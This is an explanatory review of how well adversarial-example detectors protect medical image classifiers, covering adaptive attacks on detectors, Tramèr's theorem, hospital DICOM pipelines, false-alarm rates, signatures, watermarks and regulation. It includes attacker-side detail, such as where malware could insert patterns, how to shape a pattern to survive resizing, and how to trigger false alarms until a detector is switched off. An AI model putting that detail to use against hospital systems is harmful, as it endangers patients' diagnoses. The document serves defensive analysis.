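Carlini and Wagner tested ten detectors from seven papers against input-specific attacks on handwritten digits and CIFAR-10. Six of the ten were much less effective than their developers believed, even against an attacker who didn't know a detector was in use. An attacker with perfect knowledge of the detector could get past all ten. Five gave no extra protection, three gave a little, and two helped only on the simpler images.

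They measured protection by how much larger the perturbation had to be to evade the detector. For two detectors that rely on a network trained to recognize attacks, the increase was about 10% on digits and less than 5% on CIFAR-10, although both had caught at least 98% of the standard attacks on digits. The detectors that Joel and colleagues and Pandey and Merill trained on medical images are of the same general type, so their high accuracy against standard attacks is poor evidence that they would stop an attacker who knows about them. Kernel density, which had near-perfect AUCs in the medical study by Ma and colleagues, gave some protection on digits and none on CIFAR-10.

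The detector that held up best uses dropout to check whether a prediction is stable. It still caught 60% of the attacked images in the first adaptive attack, but a better-designed attack succeeded 98% of the time. If the researchers had stopped after the first attack, they would have reported a fairly robust detector. A failed adaptive attack may therefore mean only that the attack needs a better design.

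Even so, to evade the dropout detector, the perturbation had to be about 1.8 times as large on digits as without the detector, and five times as large on CIFAR-10, although the CIFAR-10 pictures still looked unchanged. Carlini and Wagner considered randomization the most promising direction for later work.

Hirano and colleagues cited this paper when they set detection aside in their COVID-Net study. The paper gives good reason to distrust detectors in general, but it doesn't support the Hirano group's statement that universal patterns hardly affect the distribution of images. It didn't test universal patterns, and several of its detectors easily caught attacks that weren't designed to evade them. An attacker can make an attack hard to detect by adapting it to the detector, even if the ordinary version changes the distribution of images substantially.

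Attackers can also evade detectors on medical images. Yao and colleagues built input-specific attacks whose features resemble those of clean medical images, and these attacks got past a range of leading detectors.

### Why robust detection is nearly as hard as robust classification

Tramèr (2021), in *Detecting Adversarial Examples Is (Nearly) As Hard As Classifying Them*, proves that detecting attacks is closely linked to building a classifier that resists them. Researchers often turn to detection because it looks easier.

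The proof treats the classifier and detector as one system that either names a class or rejects the image. The system is robust on a clean image $x$ up to distance $\varepsilon$ if it classifies $x$ correctly and either rejects or correctly classifies every altered version within that distance. From any such system, Tramèr builds a classifier that never rejects anything and is robust up to $\varepsilon/2$. Given an altered image $\hat x$ within $\varepsilon/2$ of $x$, it works as follows:

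1. Run the original system on $\hat x$. If it names a class, return that class.
2. If it rejects $\hat x$, search all images within $\varepsilon/2$ of $\hat x$ for one that it accepts, and call that image $x'$.
3. Return the class that the system gives to $x'$.

The search always finds something, because the clean image $x$ is itself within $\varepsilon/2$ of $\hat x$ and the system accepts it. The answer is also correct, because $x'$ can't be far from $x$:

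$$d(x,x')\le d(x,\hat x)+d(\hat x,x')\le \frac{\varepsilon}{2}+\frac{\varepsilon}{2}=\varepsilon.$$

The original system never gives a wrong class within distance $\varepsilon$ of $x$, so the class of $x'$ must be right. Error-correcting codes have the same factor of two, because a code that can detect a certain number of errors can correct half as many.

Conversely, a classifier robust up to $\varepsilon/2$ yields a detector robust up to $\varepsilon$, although that detector may reject some clean images. A defender who adds a detector can therefore hope to withstand perturbations at most about twice as large.

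The proof ignores how much computation the classifier needs. Searching every image near $\hat x$ is infeasible, so no hospital could use this classifier. Tramèr replies that the construction needs no additional training data, and that a shortage of data, rather than computing power, seems to limit robust classifiers today. If so, we should be suspicious of a detection result that implies an extraordinarily robust classifier, even if that classifier is impractically slow. Tramèr has not proved this part, and acknowledges that nobody knows whether unlimited computing power could produce more robust classifiers.

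Of the 14 published detectors checked with this test, 12 had reported results that implied a classifier far more robust than any known. One CIFAR-10 detector was reported to keep 75% accuracy against perturbations with a norm of 2.9, which implies a classifier with 75% accuracy at a norm of 1.45. The best available classifier achieved 30% at that norm. Most of the 14 had not been tested against an adaptive attack. Mathematically proven results fit the factor of two much better. The best classifier with proven robustness kept 39% accuracy on CIFAR-10 against changes of up to 4 grey levels per pixel, and a detector with proven robustness kept 37% against changes of up to 8.

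The theorem assumes that the attacker can choose a different alteration for each image, and it doesn't carry over to an attacker limited to one universal pattern. Suppose a system resists every universal pattern but not every input-specific alteration. The search in step 2 starts from an image carrying the universal pattern and adds a further change that depends on the patient. The result may be an input-specific alteration that the system gets wrong, so the new classifier can fail. A detector could therefore in principle be very good against universal patterns without implying a breakthrough in classification. The theorem still matters for a hospital whose attacker can see each image before altering it, since that attacker doesn't have to use a fixed pattern.

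### Two recent claims of robustness

Malatyński and Jaworek-Korjakowska describe a detector that adds noise to a radiology image and checks how the prediction changes. They conclude by citing "the inability to craft an adaptive attack" as one of its strengths. They are more cautious when discussing limitations, where they write that the method resists adaptive attacks to the extent that it is hard to make an attack that withstands noise, and that patch attacks would be harder to catch. They dismiss patches because people can easily see them in radiological images.

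The paper contains no adaptive attack. All four of its attacks target only the classifier, so they test the detectors only against what Carlini and Wagner call a zero-knowledge attacker. The premise that noise-resistant attacks are hard to make is also doubtful, because Xu and Singh have already optimized universal patterns for photographs to withstand changes such as random noise, though not against this detector. The closest precedent is the dropout detector from 2017, which also checks whether a prediction survives randomness, and it made the attack harder but still failed.

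Against PGD on chest X-rays, the ResNet version missed 0.7% of successful attacks and flagged 2.9% of clean images, and the classifier itself was wrong on about 6% of images. Even if these errors never overlap, about 90% of images are handled correctly. The attacks changed each pixel by up to 0.01, or about 2.6 grey levels if pixels run from 0 to 1. By Tramèr's test, if the same rates held for every attack of that size, they would imply a classifier with about 90% accuracy against any attack of up to 1.3 grey levels. That would be a remarkable gain from adding a little noise to the input of an ordinary network, since PGD and BIM changed the predicted class of 93% to 100% of images without the detector. The published rates are credible for the four attacks tested, but extending them to all attacks would require much stronger evidence.

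Zhou and colleagues went further with USAD, the batch test that combines the spread of the features with their response to noise. They attacked it with an adaptive version of PGD designed to fool the classifier while keeping the test statistic low, aimed separately at each of the two statistics and at the combination. The table gives the power against standard and adaptive PGD, with a permitted false-alarm rate of 5%. The images are from CIFAR-10, every image in the window is attacked, and no pixel changes by more than 4 grey levels.

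| Test | 10 images | 20 images | 50 images |
|---|---|---|---|
| Spread | 1.000 → 0.186 | 1.000 → 0.326 | 1.000 → 0.614 |
| Response to noise | 0.486 → 0.388 | 0.828 → 0.714 | 1.000 → 0.914 |
| USAD | 1.000 → 0.818 | 1.000 → 0.998 | 1.000 → 1.000 |

The spread statistic detected standard PGD perfectly but collapsed against the adaptive attack, while the noise statistic started lower and lost much less. A hospital choosing between the two from the standard results would have picked the one that holds up worse against an adaptive attack. Zhou and colleagues suggest that an attack can suppress the unusual spread fairly easily but has trouble removing the sensitivity to noise while still fooling the classifier.

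This is evidence of robustness that most medical detectors lack, but it covers only one adaptive attack. With 10 images, USAD kept more power than either of its parts. This may be because an attacker can't suppress both signals at once, or because the combined statistic is harder to optimize, in which case a better attack would do more damage, as happened with the dropout detector. An attacker who knows about the test could also attack fewer patients. When only 20% of 50 images carried an ordinary PGD attack of the same size, USAD's power fell to 0.350.

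### One pattern has less room to hide

All these adaptive attacks could compute a new perturbation for each image. A universal perturbation must meet stricter conditions to be useful against a hospital with a detector, because the same pattern has to fool the classifier on most images and evade the detector on most of those.

Write $A(x,\delta)=1$ if the pattern $\delta$ changes the diagnosis of image $x$ without raising an alarm, and $A(x,\delta)=0$ otherwise. For patterns of a given size,

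$$\max_{\delta}\ \mathbb{E}_x\big[A(x,\delta)\big]\ \le\ \mathbb{E}_x\Big[\max_{\delta} A(x,\delta)\Big].$$

The left side is the success rate of the best universal pattern, and the right side is that of an attacker who picks the best pattern for each patient. Suppose one pattern goes undetected on half of the patients and another on the other half. An attacker who can choose between them for each patient always succeeds, while one who must use a single pattern succeeds half the time. The inequality means that a universal attack never does better than a per-patient one, but the gap could be large or negligible.

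Zhang, Benz and colleagues found, as did Co and colleagues, that smoother or fainter universal patterns cause fewer errors on photographs, so hiding a pattern from a detector probably makes it less effective. The evidence on how much less effective is indirect, because neither study measured how well a universal pattern would work if the attacker optimized it against a particular detector.

In the 2017 tests, evading detection with input-specific attacks required anything from almost no increase in perturbation size to a fivefold increase. *Adversarial Sample Detection Through Neural Network Transport Dynamics* (2023) reports a more encouraging result for a detector that follows how an image's features change from layer to layer. An adaptive attack turned 16.5% of 1,700 detected attacks into undetected ones, compared with 25.7% for a detector based on the Mahalanobis distance. According to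 the paper, attacking the network and the detector together remains difficult. These percentages are lower limits on what an attacker could achieve, because stronger attacks might succeed more often.

Researchers could directly measure how well a detector protects against universal patterns by setting it to a 1% false alarm rate, then comparing the highest fooling rate a pattern can reach while avoiding the detector with the highest rate when there is no detector. On chest X-rays, Hirano and colleagues reached a fooling rate of 81.7% without a detector. If avoiding the detector cut this to 40%, the detector would have prevented about half of the errors without raising an alarm, a benefit that the detection rate alone would not show.

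### What an outsider doesn't know

An attacker outside the hospital may not know which detector it uses, or whether it has one. Ghamizi, Cordy and colleagues (2023), in *On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness of Chest X-ray Classification*, reviewed 16 peer-reviewed studies and called access to a particular hospital's model and data unrealistic. All 16 studies gave the attacker full access to the classifier, and only five also tested an attacker with less access. Perfect knowledge is therefore a worst case, which is the right assumption for a security guarantee but probably too pessimistic for predicting real attacks.

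However, secrecy gave little protection in the 2017 tests. When Carlini and Wagner tested the kernel density detector on images of digits, they gave the attacker only 5% of the training data, none of which the defender had used. The attack still succeeded, with a perturbation no larger than before. Against the dropout detector, attacks made on a substitute network worked on the real one 90% of the time, or 98% when the perturbation was 15% larger.

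Not knowing the system may hinder an attacker more when the attack uses a universal pattern. The chest X-ray patterns that Hirano and colleagues made for one architecture fooled others only about 10% of the time, and an outsider's pattern would have to work on both a classifier and a detector that the outsider doesn't know. The outsider also can't easily check whether it does, since a hospital has no reason to tell the sender that an image set off an alarm.

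*AdaptGuard* (2023) considers an attacker who supplies a trained model for others to adapt and can use the original model to compute universal perturbations. Such a supplier would know a great deal about a hospital's classifier, but not necessarily about a detector the hospital added later. If the hospital bought both from the same company, that company would know about the detector too.

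## What limits a detector in a hospital's imaging pipeline?

In most of the experiments described so far, researchers added the pattern to an array of pixels and gave the result directly to the classifier and the detector. In a hospital, an image passes through several computers first, and each of them can change the pixels.

A scanner saves each image as a DICOM file, the standard format for medical images, which contains the pixels and details of the patient, the machine and the exposure. The hospital's network carries the file to the picture archiving and communication system (PACS), from which radiologists open images. A copy then goes to the server that runs the classifier. There, a preprocessing program selects a range of brightness, crops and shrinks the image, and converts it to the numerical format the classifier requires. The classifier's result goes back to the PACS, or into the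 radiologist's worklist or draft report.

### Where an attacker could add the pattern

The radiologists whose advice appears in Healthcare in Europe's *Radiology vs. ransomware* (2026) consider almost every transfer along this path a risk, from the electronic order for the scan, through the scanner and the archive, to the workstation and the preparation of the report. Some archives are also exposed to the internet. *Navigating the unseen peril*, a review of threats to medical images, cites a US government estimate that vulnerable imaging servers had left more than 275 million images unsecured. However, outsiders who can read images on a server can't necessarily change them.

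A universal pattern is most useful to an attacker who can change the images but not the results. Malware on one of these links, for example, would only have to add a stored array to each file that passes. An attacker who controls the classifier's server could change the result directly, and one who can edit reports has no need to alter the pixels.

Patients can bring altered images into a hospital's system. Pandey and Merill imagine a patient who could submit an altered X-ray to many hospitals at once, hoping that one returns the desired diagnosis. Reza Forghani, a neuroradiologist quoted by Healthcare in Europe, warns that the contents of patients' CDs and USB drives should never go into a hospital's system without a rigorous check. He was talking about malware, but altered images can arrive the same way. The patient could also use an input-specific perturbation, which a detector that recognizes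 only universal patterns would miss.

The patient might instead bring a printed film for the hospital to scan. Pandey and Merill argue that a universal pattern should survive the resulting changes in brightness and scale, but they don't test this. Their search made the pattern work on many X-rays, but that doesn't mean it will withstand being printed, slightly rotated and scanned into new pixels, all of which a digital copy avoids.

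### What preprocessing does to the pattern

The first step for a CT scan is usually windowing. The file can hold some 4,000 levels of density, while many classifiers take 256 grey levels, so the software picks a range of Hounsfield units and stretches it from black to white. One grey level covers about 1.6 units in a soft-tissue window 400 units wide, and about 5.9 in a lung window 1,500 units wide. A pattern designed to measure 5.4 grey levels in the soft-tissue window shrinks to 1.4 if the hospital uses the lung window. Windowing also turns everything outside the range black or white, which removes the pattern from those areas, including most of the lungs in a soft-tissue window. A detector that reads the original file can still find the pattern in those areas.

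Rounding an image to 256 grey levels (8 bits) erases changes of less than half a grey level in perfectly flat areas. Elsewhere, the image's own noise pushes some pixels across a rounding threshold, and the adversarial pattern changes how many. Rounding adds an error with a standard deviation of about 0.29 grey levels, which raises noise of 5 grey levels only to 5.01, so it barely affects the pattern or the evidence for it.

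However, the conversion can destroy other evidence. If a careless attacker edits an 8-bit copy and writes it back into a 12-bit file, the file will contain at most 256 of the 4,096 possible values. A defender could notice this immediately in the 12-bit file, but after conversion to 8 bits the image looks like any other.

Resizing matters more. Balli, Stendardo and colleagues (2026), in *Adversarial robustness of a U-Net-based model observer for CT protocol optimization*, reduced CT images of a test object from 512 × 512 to 256 × 256 pixels to save computing time, and chest X-rays often shrink much further. If the software averages each 2 × 2 block of pixels, independent noise of 10 grey levels in the original falls to 5. The effect on a pattern of 5.4 grey levels depends on how fine the pattern is.

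| Pattern in the original file | Size after shrinking (grey levels) | Rise in noise energy before shrinking | Rise in noise energy after shrinking |
|---|---|---|---|
| Checkerboard of single pixels | 0 | 29% | 0% |
| Independent at every pixel | 2.7 | 29% | 29% |
| Blocks of 2 × 2 equal pixels | 5.4 | 29% | 117% |

An attacker who knows the final size would choose the blocks. Shrinking then leaves the pattern at full strength and halves the noise that hides it, so the pattern is easier to detect in the shrunken image. The checkerboard, by contrast, would trigger a detector that runs on the original file, even though the pattern never reaches the classifier.

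Some software shrinks an image by keeping one pixel in four. An attacker then needs to alter only those pixels. In this example, the change raises the noise energy by 7% in the original file and by 29% in the image the classifier receives. It therefore makes sense to run the detector on the same pixels the classifier receives, even if a second check examines the original file.

Balli and colleagues found that some evidence remains at the smaller size. Their input-specific attacks left most global image statistics stable, but successful attacks consistently changed certain texture features. The images showed a plastic test object with simple inserts, which makes texture changes easier to measure than in a patient.

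Cropping moves the pattern relative to the edge of the image. A stored copy of a fine-grained pattern no longer matches if it is even one pixel out of place, but the defender can try many positions. Across 441 positions (up to 10 pixels in each direction), the strongest match expected by chance is about 3 standard deviations, far below the 60 that a pattern of 1 grey level reached in the earlier example. Cropping is a bigger problem for batch comparisons, which should use the uncropped files. If the software crops each X-ray around the lungs, a pattern that malware added to the whole file ends up in a different place in each crop, and averaging the crops blurs it away.

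Lossless compression restores every pixel exactly, so it does not affect an attack or a detector. Lossy JPEG compression splits the image into blocks of 8 × 8 pixels, describes each block as a sum of 64 waves, and rounds the size of each wave to a multiple of some step. Suppose a pattern typically changes each wave by 5.4 and the step is 20. In an area with no other fine detail, rounding sets about 94% of the waves to zero. This may stop a fine-grained pattern from fooling the model as well as hide it from the detector. A smooth pattern would survive better because more of its energy is in low-frequency waves, for which JPEG normally uses smaller steps.

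Compression removes fine noise from clean images too. A detector calibrated on uncompressed X-rays would therefore score compressed ones as unusually smooth, and might miss a perturbation that brings their noise back to a normal level.

These calculations use simple noise, and a hospital's software may behave differently. The hospital could measure the effect directly by adding a known pattern to a few hundred archived DICOM files and sending them through the real pipeline. It could then compare the fooling and detection rates with those for a pattern added at the last step.

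### False alarms without an attacker

*The ethical and regulatory framework of medical artificial intelligence* lists benign differences between images, such as the scanner's manufacturer, the contrast and the resolution. These can change from one week to the next, and a monitor as sensitive to texture as AdverX-Ray would probably react to many of them.

Even a modest change in the imaging pipeline can have a large effect on the false-alarm rate. The noise test of Malatyński and Jaworek-Korjakowska has a threshold of two standard deviations, so it flags 4.6% of clean images if the changes that noise causes in their predictions are normally distributed. If a new scanner makes those changes 50% larger, the same threshold flags 18%. For a scanner that produces 200 studies a day, false alarms would rise from about 9 to 36 a day.

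False alarms can also be concentrated in a small group of patients, which an average rate doesn't show. Suppose very large patients, whose X-rays are noisier, make up 5% of the total, and the detector flags 20% of their images and 2.1% of everyone else's. The overall false-alarm rate is 3.0%, but a third of the false alarms come from very large patients. Similarly, a patient with an unusual metal implant might trigger a false alarm at every follow-up scan because the implant is still there.

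Separate thresholds for each scanner and protocol would help, but the hospital would have to reset them after every upgrade using a fresh set of clean images. If malware is adding a pattern to the files, the new set will contain it, and the detector will then treat the pattern as normal for the new scanner. Using an independent copy of the images, such as one from the scanner's own disk, would avoid this if the malware alters the files later in the pipeline.

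### How many alarms would be real?

Suppose the noise method did as well against universal patterns as it did on average against input-specific ones, with 94.8% detection and 3.0% false alarms. A hospital with 1,000 clean studies a day would get 30 false alarms a day. How many genuine ones it would get depends on how common attacks are. With $\pi$ for the share of studies attacked, $D$ for the detection rate and $F$ for the false-alarm rate, the share of alarms that are real is

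$$\frac{\pi D}{\pi D+(1-\pi)F}.$$

If one study in 10,000 is attacked, this hospital sees one attack about every ten days. Over ten days, it gets an average of 300 false alarms and 0.95 real ones, so about one alarm in 317 is real.

The table repeats the calculation for lower false-alarm rates. It keeps the detection rate at 94.8%, which favors the detector because a stricter threshold would normally miss more attacks.

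| False-alarm rate | False alarms per 1,000 clean studies | Real alarms if 1 in 10,000 is attacked | Real alarms if 1 in 100 is attacked |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3% | 30 | 0.3% | 24% |
| 1% | 10 | 0.9% | 49% |
| 0.1% | 1 | 8.7% | 91% |
| 0.01% | 0.1 | 49% | 99% |

Even if a detector raised only one false alarm every ten days, half of its alarms would be false at the lower attack rate. The test sets in these studies are also too small to confirm such a low false-alarm rate. If a detector flagged none of the 624 chest X-rays that Malatyński and Jaworek-Korjakowska used, its true false-alarm rate could still be almost 0.5%. Showing with 95% confidence that the rate is below 0.01% takes about 30,000 clean images with no false alarms. In the published tests, the rate ranged from 0.9% to 5.9% depending on the classifier, the type of image and the attack, so the 3.0% figure is only a rough guide to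 what one hospital would see.

The figure of one in 10,000 is invented, because no clinical attack with a universal perturbation appears to have been documented, and the attacks described here were all experiments by researchers. Po-Hao Chen, who chairs the security committee of the Society for Imaging Informatics in Medicine (SIIM), told Healthcare in Europe that no published data exist on successful attacks against hospital radiology departments specifically, although he also said that such attacks have increased exponentially since 2000. He was referring to cyberattacks of every kind. The lack of published data is weak evidence that nobody has altered images, since a hospital without a detector could easily miss a faint pattern and attribute the wrong result to ordinary classifier error.

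Criminals have more direct ways to make money from hospitals, such as ransomware. The same article cites an FBI count of 460 ransomware attacks on US healthcare organizations in 2025. The share of studies carrying an adversarial pattern may therefore be far below one in 10,000, in which case nearly every alarm would be false.

Malware, however, would probably alter many studies at once, which would make an attack easier to detect. If it altered 100 of the day's 1,000 studies, the number of alarms would rise from about 30 to 122. The daily count normally has a standard deviation of only about 5, so even 20 altered studies, which would raise the count to about 48, would put it more than three standard deviations above normal. A hospital that tracks this count could therefore detect an attack that no single alarm could establish, provided it can rule out a new scanner as the cause. Tracking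 the count wouldn't help against one patient with an altered CD.

### Who would answer the alarms?

If each alarm took ten minutes to investigate, 30 a day would take five hours. A radiologist could rarely tell whether an alarm was real by looking at the image. *A machine and human reader study on AI diagnosis model safety* points out that an adversarial patch is often easy to spot because it disrupts the image's appearance. A faint pattern over the whole image doesn't visibly disrupt it, and the pathologist in the breast-tissue study recognized the tumour equally well with and without the perturbation. *Cybersecurity considerations for radiology departments involved with artificial intelligence* (Kelly, Quinn and colleagues, 2023) also warns that radiologists may lack the awareness or training to deal with AI-specific security problems.

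The IT department could more usefully fetch the original file from the scanner and compare it with the copy that the classifier received. If the two differ before preprocessing, someone or something has changed the image. This check requires a procedure and a person on duty to carry it out, and published practice offers little guidance. *Artificial Intelligence Across the Radiology Workflow*, a review, reports that accounts of how to monitor AI systems after deployment still vary. The American College of Radiology approved a practice parameter for imaging AI in 2026, and The ICE Community describes a related registry, Assess-AI, that helps practices monitor their AI's performance. A fall in performance would show up in the registry whether or not someone had caused it deliberately.

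When a detector flags an image, the patient still needs a diagnosis. The simplest response is to withhold the classifier's result and have the radiologist read the image without it. If the classifier only offers a second opinion, a false alarm does little harm. If it moves urgent cases to the front of the queue, a patient with a collapsed lung could lose their place because the detector flagged an unusually noisy X-ray. If a clinic relies on the classifier because it has no radiologist on duty, someone has to find a radiologist to read the image.

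Pandey and Merill favour detection partly because they think a hospital does little harm by labelling a clean image as altered. That is reasonable if a false alarm only means that the image is read without the classifier. In their own scenario, though, an alarm means that a patient may have faked an illness to get sick pay. With one true alarm in 317, a hospital that acted on the alarms would wrongly suspect 316 patients for each real case.

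An attacker who wants the classifier switched off could also exploit the response to alarms by adding a pattern that triggers the detector. The pattern needn't change any diagnosis. The single-pixel checkerboard would work against a detector that reads the original files. After a few weeks of unexplained alarms, staff may start to ignore them or disable the detector, leaving the classifier unprotected against a real attack.

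### Checking where an image came from

A hospital can avoid much of this by checking whether anyone has changed the file, which doesn't require judging what the pixels look like. The basic tool is a cryptographic hash, a short code computed from the data. Changing one pixel by one grey level gives a completely different code, so a hash detects the faintest perturbation as reliably as a crude forgery, whether the attack is universal or input-specific and however noisy the scanner is.

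A hash alone isn't enough, because an attacker who changes the image can compute a new hash for it. In the digital signature scheme in NEMA's *DICOM PS3.15 2026c* (2026), the security part of the DICOM standard, the signing device computes a hash and encrypts it with a private key. The receiving software decrypts it with the matching public key, recomputes the hash from the data it received, and compares the two. An attacker without the private key cannot produce a valid signature for an altered image.

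NEMA's *DICOM PS3.15 2024c* (2024) defines a creator signature, which lets anyone verify that the pixels have not changed since the device first made the image. It also defines an authorization signature, which confirms that the pixels are the same ones a technician or physician saw when approving the image for use. The creator signature gives more protection here, because a person who approves an image can't see whether it already contains a faint pattern.

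The creator signature is optional, even for software that supports it, so a hospital can't assume an unsigned image is suspicious. An attacker may be able to delete the signature and pass the file off as an ordinary one. The hospital can prevent this by requiring signatures from its own scanners and rejecting files that arrive without one. The standard leaves each site to decide how to issue and check the certificates that link a public key to its owner. It still permits MD5, an old hash function, but includes a note that MD5's inventors advise against it, so a hospital should choose one of the newer functions the standard allows.

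NEMA's *DICOM PS3.15 2022a* (2022) requires receiving software to guard stored images against tampering and check signatures "wherever possible", but only if its maker claims the software conforms to the relevant profile. The standard sets rules for products, so it doesn't show how many hospitals sign their images or check the signatures.

A more basic limitation is that signatures only reveal changes made after signing. If malware in the scanner or its reconstruction software adds the pattern first, the scanner signs the attacked image and every later check succeeds. The same happens if a patient prints an altered X-ray on film and another hospital digitizes it, because the film scanner creates a new image with a valid signature.

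Windowing, resizing and lossy compression change pixels, so the original signature no longer matches the image that reaches the classifier. The hospital therefore has to check the signature before preprocessing and protect the image from then on. The check would miss a pattern inserted into the server's memory afterwards.

If a patient brings images that another hospital has signed, and the receiving hospital trusts that hospital's certificate, the patient can't alter the file without invalidating the signature. For unsigned images, the receiving hospital could request the file directly from the other hospital instead of using the patient's copy. Requesting the file seems a more promising defence against the attack in the COVID-19 study than any detector tested on it, though it requires the other hospital's cooperation and doesn't help when the original is no longer available.

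### Watermarks can cause the errors they should prevent

A digital watermark can also protect an image by hiding a message in its pixels, which software can later read to confirm the image's source or locate an alteration. Unlike a signature, which is stored beside the pixels in the file and leaves them unchanged, a watermark makes a small structured change to the image, as an adversarial perturbation does.

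In *Digital Watermarking as an Adversarial Attack on Medical Image Analysis*, Apostolidis and Papakostas (2022) tested whether watermarks affect classifiers. Their method computes weighted sums of the pixels, each concentrated on one part of the image, and shifts each sum to a value from one of two sets, one encoding 0 and the other 1. The messages were 100 to 1,000 bits long. Larger shifts make the message easier to recover but also easier to see.

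One study fine-tuned three networks on brain MRI scans, chest X-rays and lung CT scans, then tested them on watermarked images. CT was the most vulnerable, with accuracy falling by almost 50% at worst. Even the weakest watermark cut the accuracy of MobileNetV2, the smallest network, by 12.2% on CT. The two larger networks, both DenseNets, lost about 5% on MRI, and only with fairly strong watermarks.

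Apostolidis and Papakostas's results reflect unfavourable conditions for a watermark. For each message length and strength, they report the watermark position that did the most damage, and some of the stronger watermarks were visible. Training the classifier on watermarked images might remove much of the problem, but a hospital would have to do this for every classifier it buys, and again if it changed the watermark.

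Watermarks would also complicate detection. One hospital's images would all carry faint changes of the same type in the same region, and a detector trained on another hospital's images might flag them all. This kind of watermark isn't strictly a universal perturbation, though, because the changes depend partly on each image.

### What the guidelines and the law require

The ACR and SIIM published joint cybersecurity guidelines for radiology in 2025, and four of the authors discussed them at SIIM's 2026 annual meeting. According to AuntMinnie's *White paper endorsed by ACR, SIIM stresses cybersecurity*, the guidelines are intended to replace a 2019 practice parameter. They recommend layers of physical, technical and administrative protection, with regular outage drills. For AI, Radiology Business' *5 takeaways from new ACR, Society for Imaging Informatics in Medicine* lists encryption, vendor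 checks and "monitoring for adversarial threats", which could cover altered images but could equally mean watching for intruders in general.

The US Food and Drug Administration's (FDA) main text on AI in medical devices, *Artificial Intelligence-Enabled Device Software Functions*, is not final. The official copy is marked "Draft – Not for Implementation" and contains only nonbinding recommendations. The FDA has put the final version on the B-list of its planned guidance. Blue Goat Cyber, a security company, dates the draft to January 2025 and still described it as a draft in October 2026.

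The law firm Hogan Lovells, in *FDA's Evolving Cybersecurity Expectations for AI/ML submissions*, reports that the FDA's guidance links model evasion, data poisoning and model theft to potential cybersecurity threats. Model evasion means using inputs designed to make a model err, including universal perturbations. 24x7 reports that the FDA also updated its broader cybersecurity guidance for medical devices to match quality rules that took effect in February 2026. This broader guidance recommends controls but doesn't mandate specific technical measures, according to Bloomberg Government's *FDA Cyber Guidance Sets Priorities for Medical Device Companies*. A manufacturer can therefore address evasion without including a detector.

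The EU AI Act's rule on accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity for high-risk systems (European Commission, *Article 15*) calls for measures, where appropriate, to prevent, detect and respond to several kinds of attack, including "inputs designed to cause the AI model to make a mistake". These measures must suit the circumstances and the risks. Manufacturers must declare a system's accuracy in its instructions, but the rule sets no minimum detection rate or maximum false-alarm rate for attacks. The Commission must also encourage benchmarks for accuracy and robustness, which could eventually fill this gap.

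Most diagnostic software will fall under this rule. According to the law firm Taylor Wessing, AI in a medical device counts as high-risk if an outside body must assess the device, as is the case for the vast majority. The duties don't apply yet. Following the amendments in the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), the European Commission says they will apply to AI embedded in regulated products from 2 August 2028.

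The rule may change again before then. A Commission proposal from December 2025 would make the medical device regulations the main framework for these products and limit how far the AI Act applies to them. In a press release from September 2026, *EU-Beratungen zu MDR/IVDR* (2026), Germany's TÜV association warned that this reform could remove medical devices from the AI Act. If it did, a European requirement to deal with adversarial images would depend on whether the revised device regulations included one.
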